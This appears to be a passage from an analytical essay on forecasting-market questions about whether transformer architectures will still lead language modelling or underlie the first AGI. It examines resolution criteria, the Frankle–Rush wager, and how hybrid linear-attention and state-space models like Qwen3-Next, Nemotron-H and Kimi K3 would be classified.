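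The opposing case is that the method gave developers a second way to turn computing power into ability. Earlier language models improved mainly because developers spent more on training. A reasoning model can also improve by using more computation on each question, since it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The method's ingredients were old, but artificial neurons and backpropagation were also decades old when deep learning took over image recognition in the early 2010s. The new part was largely the discovery of how well they worked with enough data and computing power. If that discovery counts as an insight, the discovery that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to reason arguably does too.

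The "small variation" reading fits the wording better, because Ngo and Pace named reinforcement learning in their example. The method's clearest gains have also come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, whereas deep learning transformed nearly every branch of AI. But the example covers "something like" a certain recipe, so a sufficiently original use of reinforcement learning might not be a small variation. Ngo and Pace did not say whether to count insights by their ingredients or by their effects. They acknowledged that they had not tried to make these questions very precise and invited readers to be more specific in the comments. Later questions on whether language models are enough tried to define current methods directly.

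Whether training a model to reason counts as an insight can change a forecast substantially. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI will be a scaled-up reasoning model with nothing else new, 30% that it will also need one clear insight such as a successor to backpropagation, 15% that it will need at least four such insights, and 5% that it will never arrive. If training a model to reason is a small variation, the three answers should be 50%, 30% and 15%. If it is an insight on the level of deep learning, they should be 0%, 80% and 15%, even though the forecaster expects the same things to happen.

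"More insights" in a post from November 2020 means insights after that date, so the dispute over reasoning models affects every answer from that year. Someone answering the same questions in 2026 may count from today's methods, which already include reasoning, in which case "small variations" would be a weaker claim than it was in 2020.

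## Questions with a fixed date: will transformers still lead?

Users of Metaculus and Manifold have forecast whether transformers will still lead on dates from December 2025 to January 2030. A judge can settle these questions without recognising an AGI or counting insights, but still has to decide which model is best and whether its network counts as a transformer. Settling a question about the design of the first AGI will require much the same decision about its network, so the dated questions are a useful test of the criteria.

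### Barnett's question for December 2025

Barnett opened Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) seven weeks after his question on deep learning. It concerned language modelling and was due to resolve on 1 December 2025. In October 2024 the community prediction from 61 forecasters was 85%. The mean was 84%, one point lower, whereas the mean and median on his deep-learning question were ten points apart at about the same time. This smaller group probably contained few firm dissenters.

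The surviving copies of the page, the latest from November 2025, don't include the resolution criteria, the benchmark or the outcome. The plain meaning of the title should have made Yes the easy answer, because the strongest models with published designs were still transformers or close relatives. But "state of the art for language modeling" also has a narrower meaning, which could have complicated the resolution.

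In the narrow sense, language modelling is predicting the next token, and researchers score it by perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. When Barnett wrote the question, researchers often compared models by their perplexity on a fixed collection of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. Companies now have little reason to compete on this measure with their best models. A small academic network with no attention layers could therefore have the lowest perplexity on the Wikipedia articles while every leading chatbot was a transformer. An administrator who read the title narrowly would then have to answer No, which is surely not what most forecasters had in mind.

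### How the forecasts moved as the dates approached

A second question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), has a date 13 months later. It opened on 14 May 2024 and is due to resolve on 2 January 2027, based on the situation on 1 January. Aldred and elifland wrote the question, which had 13 forecasters and a community prediction of 72% in October 2024. The forecasts on both questions then rose.

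| Date of copy | Barnett's question (December 2025) | Aldred and elifland's question (1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 85%, 61 forecasters | 72%, 13 forecasters |
| January 2025 | 87%, 62 forecasters | No copy |
| February 2025 | No copy | 90%, 16 forecasters |
| August 2025 | 90%, 65 forecasters | 92%, number not shown |
| November 2025 | 94%, 66 forecasters | 98%, 19 forecasters |

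Some of the rise would have happened without any news about AI, because a rival has less time to appear as the date approaches. In October 2024, the 85% forecast covered about 14 months and the 72% forecast about 27 months. If the risk of transformers losing their lead is the same every month, both forecasts imply a risk of roughly 1.2% a month, so the two groups of forecasters agreed closely even though their figures were 13 points apart.

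A year later, the two forecasts no longer implied the same monthly risk. At the old risk, the forecast for January 2027 should have risen from 72% to about 84% by November 2025. It reached 98%, which implies a risk of about 0.14% a month, so forecasters apparently thought a replacement was far less likely than before. But the forecast for December 2025 was 94% with four weeks to go, when the old risk would have put it at about 99%. Old forecasts may have lowered it. Under Metaculus' default rule, forecasts up to six months old would still have counted, and one entered in May at the old monthly risk would have been 92%. Some people may also have forecast a few percent lower in case the criteria were read in an odd way.

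In the copy of 3 November 2025, the forecast chance that transformers would lead was higher for January 2027 than for December 2025. If the two questions had the same criteria, these forecasts would be consistent only if transformers might lose the lead and then regain it. But the criteria may well differ, since a model can lose on several benchmarks and still be ahead on most of them. Different people also answered the two questions.

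The 98% comes from very few people. Under the weighting formula that Metaculus has used, the newest five of the 19 forecasts carry slightly more than half of the total weight. The supporting material on the page wasn't much help either. In the February 2025 copy, the "key factors" that Metaculus listed beside the question included a claim that PaLM (from 2022) and Megatron NLG (from 2021) were currently leading on performance.

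Another key factor was that Eagle 7B, the fifth version of a recurrent network called RWKV, had beaten traditional transformers on benchmarks. Eagle has only seven billion parameters (the adjustable weights), so its results against models of similar size do not threaten the lead of much larger transformers. According to Latent Space (2024), a podcast for AI engineers, Eagle's developers had shipped it to 1.5 billion Windows computers, but that number is irrelevant to a question about benchmarks.

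### The wager between Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush

Aldred and elifland's page carries the tag "Johnathan Francke", apparently a misspelling of Jonathan Frankle, who has a public bet on nearly the same question. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, took the other side. The surviving accounts of the bet do not give the stakes. MLSys's abstract for *Do we need Attention?*, a conference talk that the bet inspired, calls it an "off-hand wager".

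Rush explained his side in an interview with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts (Potts 2022, *Podcast episode*). He had become interested in S4, an early state-space network, and hoped that a researcher with a small budget could still come up with something radically new. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed since 2017, he had also concluded that their core structure was the same in every important way and that code from 2017 was still roughly right. He wondered whether that would be true in another five years.

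Rush nevertheless expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so laboratories avoid risky changes even if a better design exists. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes any other design harder to try. Rush therefore saw the bet as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. He also doubted that transformers owe their success to any special resemblance to human thought. He told Potts it would be "a real coincidence" if the design that runs fastest on existing hardware were also the smartest.

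Frankle was still confident two years later. By then chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, he discussed the bet on 12 November 2024 in Unsupervised Learning's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle* (2024). According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, he felt "very good" about his side. He said researchers had published countless small improvements to early transformers, yet developers still trained something close to the original, which he took as a sign that the 2017 design had found a sweet spot. Before transformers, the best language systems used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. Since the field had needed roughly a generation to move from LSTMs to transformers, he thought it ahistorical to expect the next great design at any moment.

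Researchers introduced LSTMs in 1997 and transformers in 2017. One replacement in 20 years suggests that the risk of another is roughly 5% a year, or 10% over the 26 months between the interview and the date of the bet. That would justify giving Frankle about a 90% chance of winning, close to the Metaculus forecast a few months later. But one replacement is a tiny sample, and many more people are looking for the next design than in 1997. Frankle himself conceded that LSTMs might have done very well if developers had put as much effort into scaling them as they put into scaling transformers.

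### Why a rival might overtake, and why none has

The best argument for Rush's side has become stronger since he made the bet. In his talk for Latent Space, the researcher Dan Fu pointed out that models that reason at length before answering produce very long sequences, for which attention requires especially large amounts of computation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens as one that writes 1,000. A design whose computation grows in proportion to sequence length would need much less of it for the kind of work developers now care about most.

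Around 2020, Fu said, researchers tried simplified forms of attention that should have needed less computation, but the results were often worse and the programs ran more slowly on real hardware. S4 did better from 2022 onwards. It borrowed methods that electrical engineers use to model signals, and its developers found a way to process a whole sequence at once during training, which older recurrent networks could not do efficiently.

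The fixed size of a recurrent network's memory is harder to overcome, because the network has to discard parts of a document before it receives a question about it. *Just Read Twice*, one of the papers that Latent Space collected, tested a simple remedy: repeating the text in the prompt. This raised scores by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks, a large gain that shows how much the models had been losing on the first reading.

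Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives to standard attention and compared how much time and memory they need. They considered both when and where transformers may be surpassed. Both matter for a bet about "most" tasks, because a recurrent network could be the best choice for very long documents or for phones and still lose on most benchmarks.

### Why Manifold traders are less sure than Metaculus users

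Traders on the Manifold market that simulates the wager are much less confident in Frankle's side than Metaculus forecasters are. The market's price was 56% in a copy from August 2025, with 126 traders, and 64% in April 2026, with 129. The Metaculus forecast for the same date as the wager was 98% by November 2025. "Transformer-like" is, if anything, broader than "transformer", so the wording alone should have made the Manifold price higher than the Metaculus forecast.

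Traders' reluctance to tie up mana cannot explain a gap this large. In April 2026, someone certain of a YES could have bought shares at about 0.64 mana each and expected a 56% profit by January. Traders were more likely unsure how Frankle and Rush would settle the bet. One complained that the linked page contained no details, and another asked about hybrid networks such as Jamba and apparently got no answer. A trader who is sure that the leading model will contain attention layers, but sees a 60% chance that it will be a hybrid and a 50% chance that hybrids count, should still value a YES share at only 0.70 mana.

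The bettors do seem to have settled how to treat mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A trader who had talked to Rush reported on Manifold that such a network counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Dubach (2026) writes in his blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that over 60% of frontier models released in 2025 use mixtures of experts. Without this concession, Frankle might have lost even if nobody had invented a new architecture.

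Potts raised the case of diffusion models, which the bettors had not settled. These models start with random noise and turn it into an image or text over many rounds of correction. Rush gave the example of Imagen, an image generator he described as mostly T5, a transformer, with a diffusion model on top. He was not sure whether a diffusion model made mainly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle about it. The two can leave the point open for years because their bet is a friendly one, but traders who have staked mana on the result have to guess what they will agree.

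One trader sold a NO position for a different reason, believing that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead. If that is right, transformers could keep their lead mainly because few people are trying to replace them.

### Carlini's test of recognisability

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, thought people made claims about AI that were too vague to refute. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he published about 30 questions for readers to answer with probabilities or ranges. In one, readers estimate the chance that the best AI system will be recognisable as a slight modification of the transformer-based language models of 2024. This question was copied on Manifold as *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs*, with one answer for 1 January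 2027 and another for 1 January 2030.

In a copy from November 2025, the prices were 80% for 2027 and 52% for 2030. If a design that loses its lead never regains it, these prices imply a 65% chance that transformers will still lead in 2030 if they lead in 2027. However, only four people had traded, for a total of 72 mana, so the prices reflect little more than a few bets.

Answers to Carlini's survey are another reason for some caution. For half of the questions, he asked readers for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) showed that on a question about competitive programming, at most half of the ranges could be right, whatever happened. This can happen when ranges are narrow and spread out. For example, if four people answer 10–30, 20–40, 50–70 and 60–80, no number falls in more than two of the ranges. Carlini found similar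 overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models useless.

Under the question's test, the best system of 2027 or 2030 should be recognisable as an improved Llama, just as someone from 2017 could recognise the transformer of their own day in Llama 3, an openly available model from 2024. Diffusion models, state-space models and any other non-transformers count as new architectures.

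The comparison allows for quite large changes. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a network with an encoder that read a sentence in one language and a decoder that wrote it in another. Llama 3 has no encoder, and its developers also changed how the network represents the order of tokens, how it keeps its numbers within a manageable range, and which non-linear function it applies. But both networks have the same basic arrangement, in which attention layers alternate with small ordinary networks that process each token separately. If dropping the encoder counts as a slight modification, a mixture of experts should count as one too.

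A hybrid is much harder to judge. The engineer from 2024 would recognise both kinds of layer, since Mamba had already appeared, but might call the network a modified Llama or a modified Mamba depending on which layers were more numerous or seemed more important. The criteria require the network to be recognisable as one particular thing but set no minimum share of attention.

Gradual change would make the test even harder. Suppose developers replace a quarter of the attention layers in 2026, half of the rest in 2027, and all the others by 2029. Each new model looks like a slight modification of the one before, but the last has no attention at all. Someone who saw only the models from 2024 and 2030 would recognize a new architecture, but a judge who had gotten used to each change might not, and would be too inclined to answer Yes. The judge would do better to compare the final design directly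 with Llama 3, preferably by putting the two programs side by side, much as Rush did with his code from 2017.

Somebody needs access to a system's program to check whether it is a transformer. In his talk, Fu first used Google's Gemini to explain how a model compares every word of an uploaded book with every other, then switched to Llama because Gemini's architecture was not publicly known. If the architecture of the best system in January 2030 is also secret, even a perfect definition of a transformer will not settle the question.

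### "Derived", "like" and "recognisable"

Barnett's word "derived" refers to ancestry, and a model can be very different from the one it descends from. In an extreme case described by Latent Space, the RWKV team took Qwen 32B, a transformer that someone else had trained, and modified it with their own linear attention layers. The resulting model is literally derived from a transformer, but its attention, the feature that matters most here, no longer works like a transformer's.

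Linear attention also shows how hard it is to distinguish transformers from recurrent networks. In standard attention, the network multiplies a number for the current token (the query) by a number for an earlier token (the key) and raises e to the power of the result. Linear attention, in its simplest form, omits that last step. If the query is 2, and three earlier tokens have keys of 1, 2 and 3 and values of 10, 5 and 4, the result before the final division is 2×1×10 + 2×2×5 + 2×3×4, or 64. This equals 2 × (1×10 + 2×5 + 3×4), and the network can keep the sum in brackets as a running total, which goes from 10 to 20 to 32 as the tokens arrive, so it doesn't have to revisit earlier tokens. The same calculation is therefore both a form of attention and a recurrent network with a memory of fixed size. Standard attention doesn't allow this shortcut, because the query can't be taken outside the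 brackets once it is part of a power of e.

Developers can now convert large transformers in this way at low cost, but the converted models are not yet as good as the originals. LoLCATs, another paper in Latent Space's collection, describes a method that trains linear attention layers to imitate a transformer's original attention layers. With a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, the method closed 78% of the gap that earlier methods had left between the converted model and the original on a broad test of knowledge. If a later method closed the whole gap, a converted model could take the lead, and "transformer derived" would still describe it accurately.

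A question about "transformer-like" models has to define which similarities count. Barnett later wrote a thorough definition for Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a market on models that handle images or sound as well as text. The network must have self-attention or a close approximation to it, layers that process each position separately, and some way to represent order. Many changes are permitted, including simplified attention, memory layers, external tools, and any number of recurrent or convolutional layers "in combination with" self-attention. A network with attention in one layer out of ten would probably qualify. The market also stays unresolved until the architecture becomes public, which may never happen. In September 2025 its ten traders gave this very broad category only 63%, perhaps because too few people had traded to correct the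 price.

Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* uses a much looser standard of "recognisable" than Carlini's question. Its creator wanted to detect only a change as great as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. The market resolves No if the best model differs from transformers by at least that much, and Yes if it is still recognisable as a modified transformer. It also resolves Yes if no model is clearly ahead, because nothing has overtaken transformers. The price was 97% in December 2025, with 70 traders. The rules don't cover a model that is too different to be recognisable but not different enough for a No, and converted models with linear attention could fall into that gap.

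The same leading model could therefore get different answers. The table shows the most natural reading of each set of criteria.

| Design of the leading model | Barnett's list for 2027 | The market for 2026 | Carlini's question | Frankle and Rush's wager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Rush reportedly agreed |
| Attention mixed with state-space layers | Yes | Probably yes | Unclear | Unsettled |
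| Linear attention throughout | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unsettled |
| State-space layers only | No | Probably no | No | Probably no |
| Text diffusion with transformer blocks | Probably yes | Unclear | No | Unsettled |

Barnett's list is the easiest of these to apply, because a judge with access to the design can check it point by point. But so many designs would qualify that a Yes would reveal little about how the model works. The market for 2026 is better for identifying a revolutionary change, while Carlini's question would detect a smaller one. The weakest part of Carlini's question is its treatment of diffusion. Diffusion is a way of producing an output, and a developer can use a transformer to do it, so the question could resolve No even if the network itself had hardly changed.

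Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* counts adoption by companies and researchers as well as benchmark results, across language, vision, multimodal learning and time series. In April 2026, its six traders put the chance of a loss of dominance at 15%. Most companies might take a year or two to switch to a better design, and transformers would still count as dominant in the meantime.

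### What a Yes would imply about AGI

If transformers still lead in January 2027, forecasters should become only slightly more confident that the first AGI will be one. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%. If the first AGI is a transformer, transformers will almost certainly still lead then, say with a probability of 98%. If the first AGI is something else, transformers will probably still lead in January 2027, say with a probability of 90%, because the replacement has years to arrive. On these numbers, a Yes raises the forecaster's estimate from 50% to about 52%, while a No lowers it to about 17%.

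A Yes is stronger evidence for someone who expects AGI very soon. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and is not a transformer, its design should already be doing well by January, so the 90% chance of a Yes might fall to 50%. A Yes would then raise the forecaster's probability that the first AGI will be a transformer from 50% to 66%. Because timing matters this much, people can give transformers a 98% chance of leading in January 2027 and only an even chance of being the first AGI without contradicting themselves, as traders roughly did on Manifold in February 2026.

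The question also only compares transformers with their rivals, so they could stay ahead even if every design stopped improving far short of AGI. If Rush is right about hardware and caution, transformers might keep their lead even after somebody found a better design, because nobody would pay to train it at full size. A Yes would then reflect the cost of switching, which might look much smaller to a laboratory that believed a new design would get it to AGI.

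A No would need equally careful reading. If Frankle and Rush decided that the leading model was a hybrid and not transformer-like, Rush would win even though the model still relied on attention. The same model could count as a transformer in Manifold's AGI market, where the test is whether attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens.

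## Will the first AGI be a transformer? Networks that mix attention with other layers

Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer has more detailed criteria than most, and many of them concern networks that combine attention with other layers. AI companies now build some of their strongest openly available models this way. In several of these models, most of the mixing between tokens happens in layers that experts could fairly call either linear attention or recurrent layers. The market's answer for such a model depends on which name the judge accepts.

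The market's probability fell from 51% in Manifold's copy of 1 February 2026 to 44% in the copy of 23 February, the latest available. Neither copy shows when the market opened or how many people had traded. The only visible trade is a 100-mana purchase of YES by a user who asked anyone wanting NO to get in touch. Trading was therefore probably thin, and one or two bets could account for the whole fall.

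### What counts as a transformer

Manifold's criteria require attention layers to do most of the mixing between tokens. Standard attention, linear attention and "other direct variants" all count. A network fails if it relies mainly on recurrence, on state-space operations, or on convolution, which combines each token with its neighbours using fixed weights. The criteria list LSTMs, Mamba, RWKV and S4 as examples that fail.

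A hybrid qualifies as a transformer only if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, "measured by parameter count in the relevant layers". If the answer is ambiguous or can't be determined from public information, the judge goes by how the developers describe the model. Other clauses cover systems made of several models and void the market if no AGI has arrived by 2049.

The judge should also ignore any document search attached to the model and look only at the core network. Mixture-of-experts networks still count as transformers "if their underlying experts use attention-based processing". The creator surely meant to include these networks, but read literally, the condition would exclude nearly all of them, because the experts are usually small ordinary networks that process one token at a time, while separate layers handle attention.

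The treatment of linear attention is a more serious problem. The definition first describes standard self-attention, as Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and then widens this to include linear attention. It then lists RWKV among the designs that don't qualify, although RWKV's developers describe its layers as linear attention. The definition therefore both includes and excludes the same layer, and the equations show that the problem extends beyond RWKV.

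### Linear attention and state-space layers as equations

Apart from a final division, the running total in linear attention can be written as a state, S, which the layer updates with each token's key, k, and value, v, and reads with its query, q, to get the output, o:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜ

oₜ = qₜSₜ

In a real layer, the key and the value are lists of numbers. The layer multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, so the state is a grid.

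Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) introduced this form of attention in *Transformers are RNNs* because standard attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. They called their networks "linear transformers", which supports the market creator's decision to count linear attention. But they also showed that such a network can run as a recurrent one.

A state-space layer has a state too, usually written h:

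hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the input and y is the output. A controls how much of the old state is kept at each step, B controls how the input enters the state, and C controls how the layer reads the state. S4 uses the same A, B and C for every token, while Mamba can change them according to the input.

The two pairs of equations have the same form. The value in linear attention corresponds to x, the key to B and the query to C. The remaining difference is that linear attention keeps all of its old state at every step, as if A were always 1, whereas a state-space layer usually lets the old state fade.

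### Why one layer can be both

In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) proved that a state-space model (SSM) layer is also a form of linear attention if A is a single number that shrinks every part of the state equally.

Suppose A is 0.5 at every step, and the three tokens are those from the earlier example of linear attention, with keys of 1, 2 and 3, values of 10, 5 and 4, and a final query of 2. The state starts at 1 × 10, which is 10. The layer halves it and adds the next product, 2 × 5, which gives 15. It halves that and adds 3 × 4, which gives 19.5. Multiplying 19.5 by the query of 2 gives an output of 39.

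An attention calculation gives the same output without using a running state. The network compares the last token's query with each key, as attention normally does, then multiplies each result by a "mask" value that makes older tokens count for less. The mask is 0.25 for the first token, which has faded twice, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. The contributions are 2 × 1 × 0.25 × 10 = 5, 2 × 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 10 and 2 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 24, which add up to 39.

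This works for any keys, values and queries, even if the fading changes from one token to the next. Both procedures compute the same function, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one the network used. Dao and Gu complain that people often confuse attention, which is a function, with one particular algorithm for computing it. Their layer, the core of the Mamba-2 network, uses both algorithms during training. It cuts the text into chunks, applies the attention form within each chunk, and carries a recurrent state from one chunk to the next.

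The proof does not extend to standard attention, and Dao and Gu acknowledge in a footnote that their title overstates the result. The exact match also excludes the original Mamba, because it lets different parts of its state fade at different rates. But Dao and Gu also proved a broader result in the other direction, that any linear-type attention that can run as a fast recurrence must be a state-space model.

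That second result implies that linear attention, which is on the market's accepted list, is a special case of the state-space operations on its excluded list. A network that uses linear attention therefore belongs to both categories, and a judge cannot resolve the conflict by studying the network more closely.

### The layers in recent hybrids

Companies mostly use a more elaborate recurrent layer than the one in the proof. Plain linear attention only ever adds to its state. If it has stored a value of 10 under a key of 1 and then receives a value of 4 under the same key, the state becomes 14, a mixture of old and new. A layer that uses the delta rule first subtracts some of what it has already stored under that key. With one number for each quantity, the update is:

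Sₜ = aₜ(1 − bₜkₜ²)Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜ

The number a controls how much the old state fades, and b controls how strong the correction is. With no fading, the layer replaces the old 10 with 4 if b is 1, and with 7 if b is 0.5. In a real layer, the correction mainly affects the part of the state that corresponds to the key, so the layer can update one fact without erasing the rest.

Two relevant versions of this layer are Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Each layer runs several smaller calculations, called heads, side by side. Gated DeltaNet fades each head's state at a single rate, while KDA lets different parts of the state fade at different rates. If those rates are all equal, KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet, as Frankenstein Transformer's *KDA Attention*, the documentation of an independent implementation, explains.

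Dao and Gu's exact result does not cover either version, because of the correction. Without it, Gated DeltaNet would have essentially the same update as Mamba-2. KDA is also mathematically close to S4, which is on the market's excluded list. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes KDA's update as a specialised variant of "diagonal-plus-low-rank" matrices, and the original S4 used matrices of that broad type.

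Zhang and colleagues call KDA linear attention, and in the same sentence they refer to its "finite-state RNN memory". SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) and SGLang's *Kimi K3* also call it linear attention. Engineers who run the layer still have to treat it as recurrent. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can save work by reusing what it stored for that text. This is easy with standard attention, which stores every token separately, but a recurrent layer keeps only its latest state, so the server needs a copy saved at the right point. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running language models, had to change how it reuses stored work to support KDA without saving the recurrent state too often.

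### Counting attention's share

A network might have 48 layers that mix information between tokens, of which 12 use full (standard) attention and 36 use a linear recurrent layer of the same size. Attention's share is 100% if the 36 count as linear attention and 25% if they count as recurrence. Both figures are far from the market's threshold of one half, so a small counting error would not change the result, but classifying the 36 layers differently would.

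Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses this layout. According to Qwen's model card, a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer repeats 12 times. By a rough calculation from the published dimensions, the main weight matrices hold about 18.9 million parameters in each full-attention layer and about 25.2 million in each Gated DeltaNet layer. Full attention therefore accounts for 226 million of the 1,132 million parameters in these matrices, or 20%. Each layer also has an output gate, and including gates of the likely size raises the share to about 21%.

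The phrase "relevant layers" is somewhat ambiguous because each mixing layer in Qwen3-Next is paired with a large set of experts, which hold most of the model's 80 billion parameters but don't move information between tokens. Counting the experts as part of the relevant layers would give a share of almost exactly 25%, because every block has the same number of experts.

The models in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) rely much less on attention. The smaller model has four attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 24 ordinary layers that process each token separately. The larger one has 10, 54 and 54. Based on the published dimensions, attention accounts for about 6% of the combined parameters in the attention and Mamba-2 layers of each model. NVIDIA reports that the larger model beat Llama 3.1 70B, a transformer with more parameters, on 16 of 17 tasks.

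The newest of these hybrids are much larger. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. Full attention would hold more than half of the mixing parameters only if each of its layers were almost three times the size of a KDA layer.

| Model | Full-attention layers | Other mixing layers | Full attention's share of mixing layers | Its share of their parameters |
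|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 12 | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 25% | About 20% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 4 | 24 Mamba-2 | 14% | About 6% |
| Nemotron-H 56B | 10 | 54 Mamba-2 | 16% | About 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 69 KDA | 26% | Unclear |

If the other layers count as linear attention, every share in the table becomes 100%.

The most defensible ruling would be Yes for Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 and No for Nemotron-H. The criteria explicitly accept linear attention, which is what the developers of the first two call their layers, and explicitly exclude Mamba. But Nemotron-H would then fail despite having the best mathematical claim of the three to be all attention. Dao and Gu proved an exact match between its Mamba-2 layers and linear attention, while the layers in the other two, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, are further from it.

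These cases matter because a hybrid could plausibly be the first AGI, given how close K3 has come to the leading models. In Kimi's own comparison from July 2026, K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test, K3 scored well below Claude without tools, at 43.5% to 53.3%. These figures deserve some suspicion because Kimi was reporting its own results, and other companies have released stronger models since.

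Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, as another network that mixes KDA with attention. He also describes K3's "attention residuals", which might confuse a judge. They use attention scores to combine the outputs of earlier layers, so they carry information through the depth of the network. Despite their name, they shouldn't count towards the total, because they don't move anything between tokens.

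### Would another measure work better?

Anyone with the published design can check a parameter count, but engineers can change a layer's size without much changing what it does. For example, each full-attention layer in Qwen3-Next has 16 sets of queries but only two sets of keys and values, which saves memory. With 16 of each, full attention's share of the mixing parameters would be about 31% instead of 20%, although the layers would do much the same job.

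Counting layers is even simpler and gives similar results, and both counts lead to the same verdict for every model in the table. But it gives every layer equal weight, which could mislead if a developer mixed layers of very different sizes.

Measuring computation seems closer to what the question's creator meant by the amount of mixing, but the result depends on the length of the text. For each new token, a full-attention layer in Qwen3-Next performs about 19 million multiplications with its main weights, plus about 8,200 for every earlier token. A Gated DeltaNet layer performs roughly 27 million per token, regardless of the text's length.

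| Length of text | Full attention's approximate share of mixing computation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 25% |
| 7,500 tokens | 50% |
| 262,144 tokens | Over 95% |

So even if Gated DeltaNet didn't count as attention, the same network would fail the test on a short question and pass it on a long report. The length at which it starts to pass depends on which operations the judge counts. Including the gates moves that length closer to 10,000 tokens. Counting only the multiplications that carry information from one token to another, and not those that prepare each token separately, lowers it to several hundred.

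A measure based on computation would also shift sharply with changes that have little to do with the basic design. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which Raschka dates to November 2026, keeps K3's 69 KDA layers, but in the other 24 each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. Full attention at K3's maximum length of 1,048,576 tokens would involve 512 times as many positions. Selecting the positions takes some computation, but attention's share of the total would still fall sharply on long texts, even though the number of attention layers stayed the same.

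Another approach is to remove one type of layer at a time and measure how much worse the network gets. Suppose a hybrid's average prediction error is 2.0, and it rises to 2.6 without the full-attention layers and to 6.0 without the recurrent layers. The increases are 0.6 and 4.0, so attention accounts for 0.6 of the combined 4.6, or 13%. But if the test is to find one phone number in a long document, accuracy might fall to near zero whichever type is removed. Both types would then look indispensable, and there would be no sensible way to calculate how much each one contributes.

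Removing layers from a trained network also disrupts the remaining layers, which have learned to use the missing layers' outputs. Training two networks from scratch is a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues did this with the same training recipe for a KDA hybrid and a network that used only full attention, and the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated. This is good evidence that recurrent layers can do much of what attention does. It doesn't show that the attention layers the hybrid kept were unimportant, and it gives no percentage that a judge could compare with one half.

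How a layer stores information about earlier tokens would be a clearer test of whether it counts as attention. A full-attention layer in Qwen3-Next stores 1,024 numbers for every token, while the state of a Gated DeltaNet layer holds 524,288 numbers regardless of the text's length. The two use the same amount of memory at 512 tokens, but at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens, the full-attention layer stores 512 times as much. If only layers that keep earlier tokens separately available counted as attention, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-2 would not count, whatever their developers called them. The selective attention in K3.1 Pro would still count, because an earlier token that the network ignores at one step remains available at the next.

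This rule would need an exception or two, such as one for sliding-window attention. In that design, each token attends only to the most recent text, so the memory stops growing once the window is full. The creator would also have to drop linear attention from the accepted list. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 would then fail the majority test, which would probably surprise traders who had read the current criteria.

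Manifold's market on robotic AGI doesn't use the majority test. Like Barnett's market for 2027, it allows networks that combine self-attention with recurrent layers, so Nemotron-H, with its four or ten attention layers, would seem to qualify. However, the same definition requires positional encoding, an explicit signal of each token's position, which developers now sometimes omit. NVIDIA's hybrids have none, and according to Raschka, neither does Kimi K3, so a strict judge could reject them.

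Despite its broader definition, the robotic market was priced lower, at 31% with eight traders on 7 February 2026. It resolves No if nobody builds a robotic AGI before 2100, which gives traders an extra reason to bet against it.

### When the developer publishes no architecture

These calculations require a published design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer counts of their leading models, so if one of them builds the first AGI, the judge may have nothing to count. In that case, the market treats the system as a transformer by default if the developer markets or describes it as one, but not if the developer markets it as a "post-transformer or alternative architecture".

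This fallback clause makes the market easier to settle, but the result then depends on how the company describes its network rather than on the network itself. Companies often have commercial reasons to present a model as new, and few have any reason to volunteer that they still use a design from 2017. A laboratory might add one new memory layer to an ordinary transformer and advertise a "new architecture". Its system could then count as an alternative to the transformer even though attention still did nearly all of the mixing. Another laboratory might replace most of its attention layers without announcing the change.

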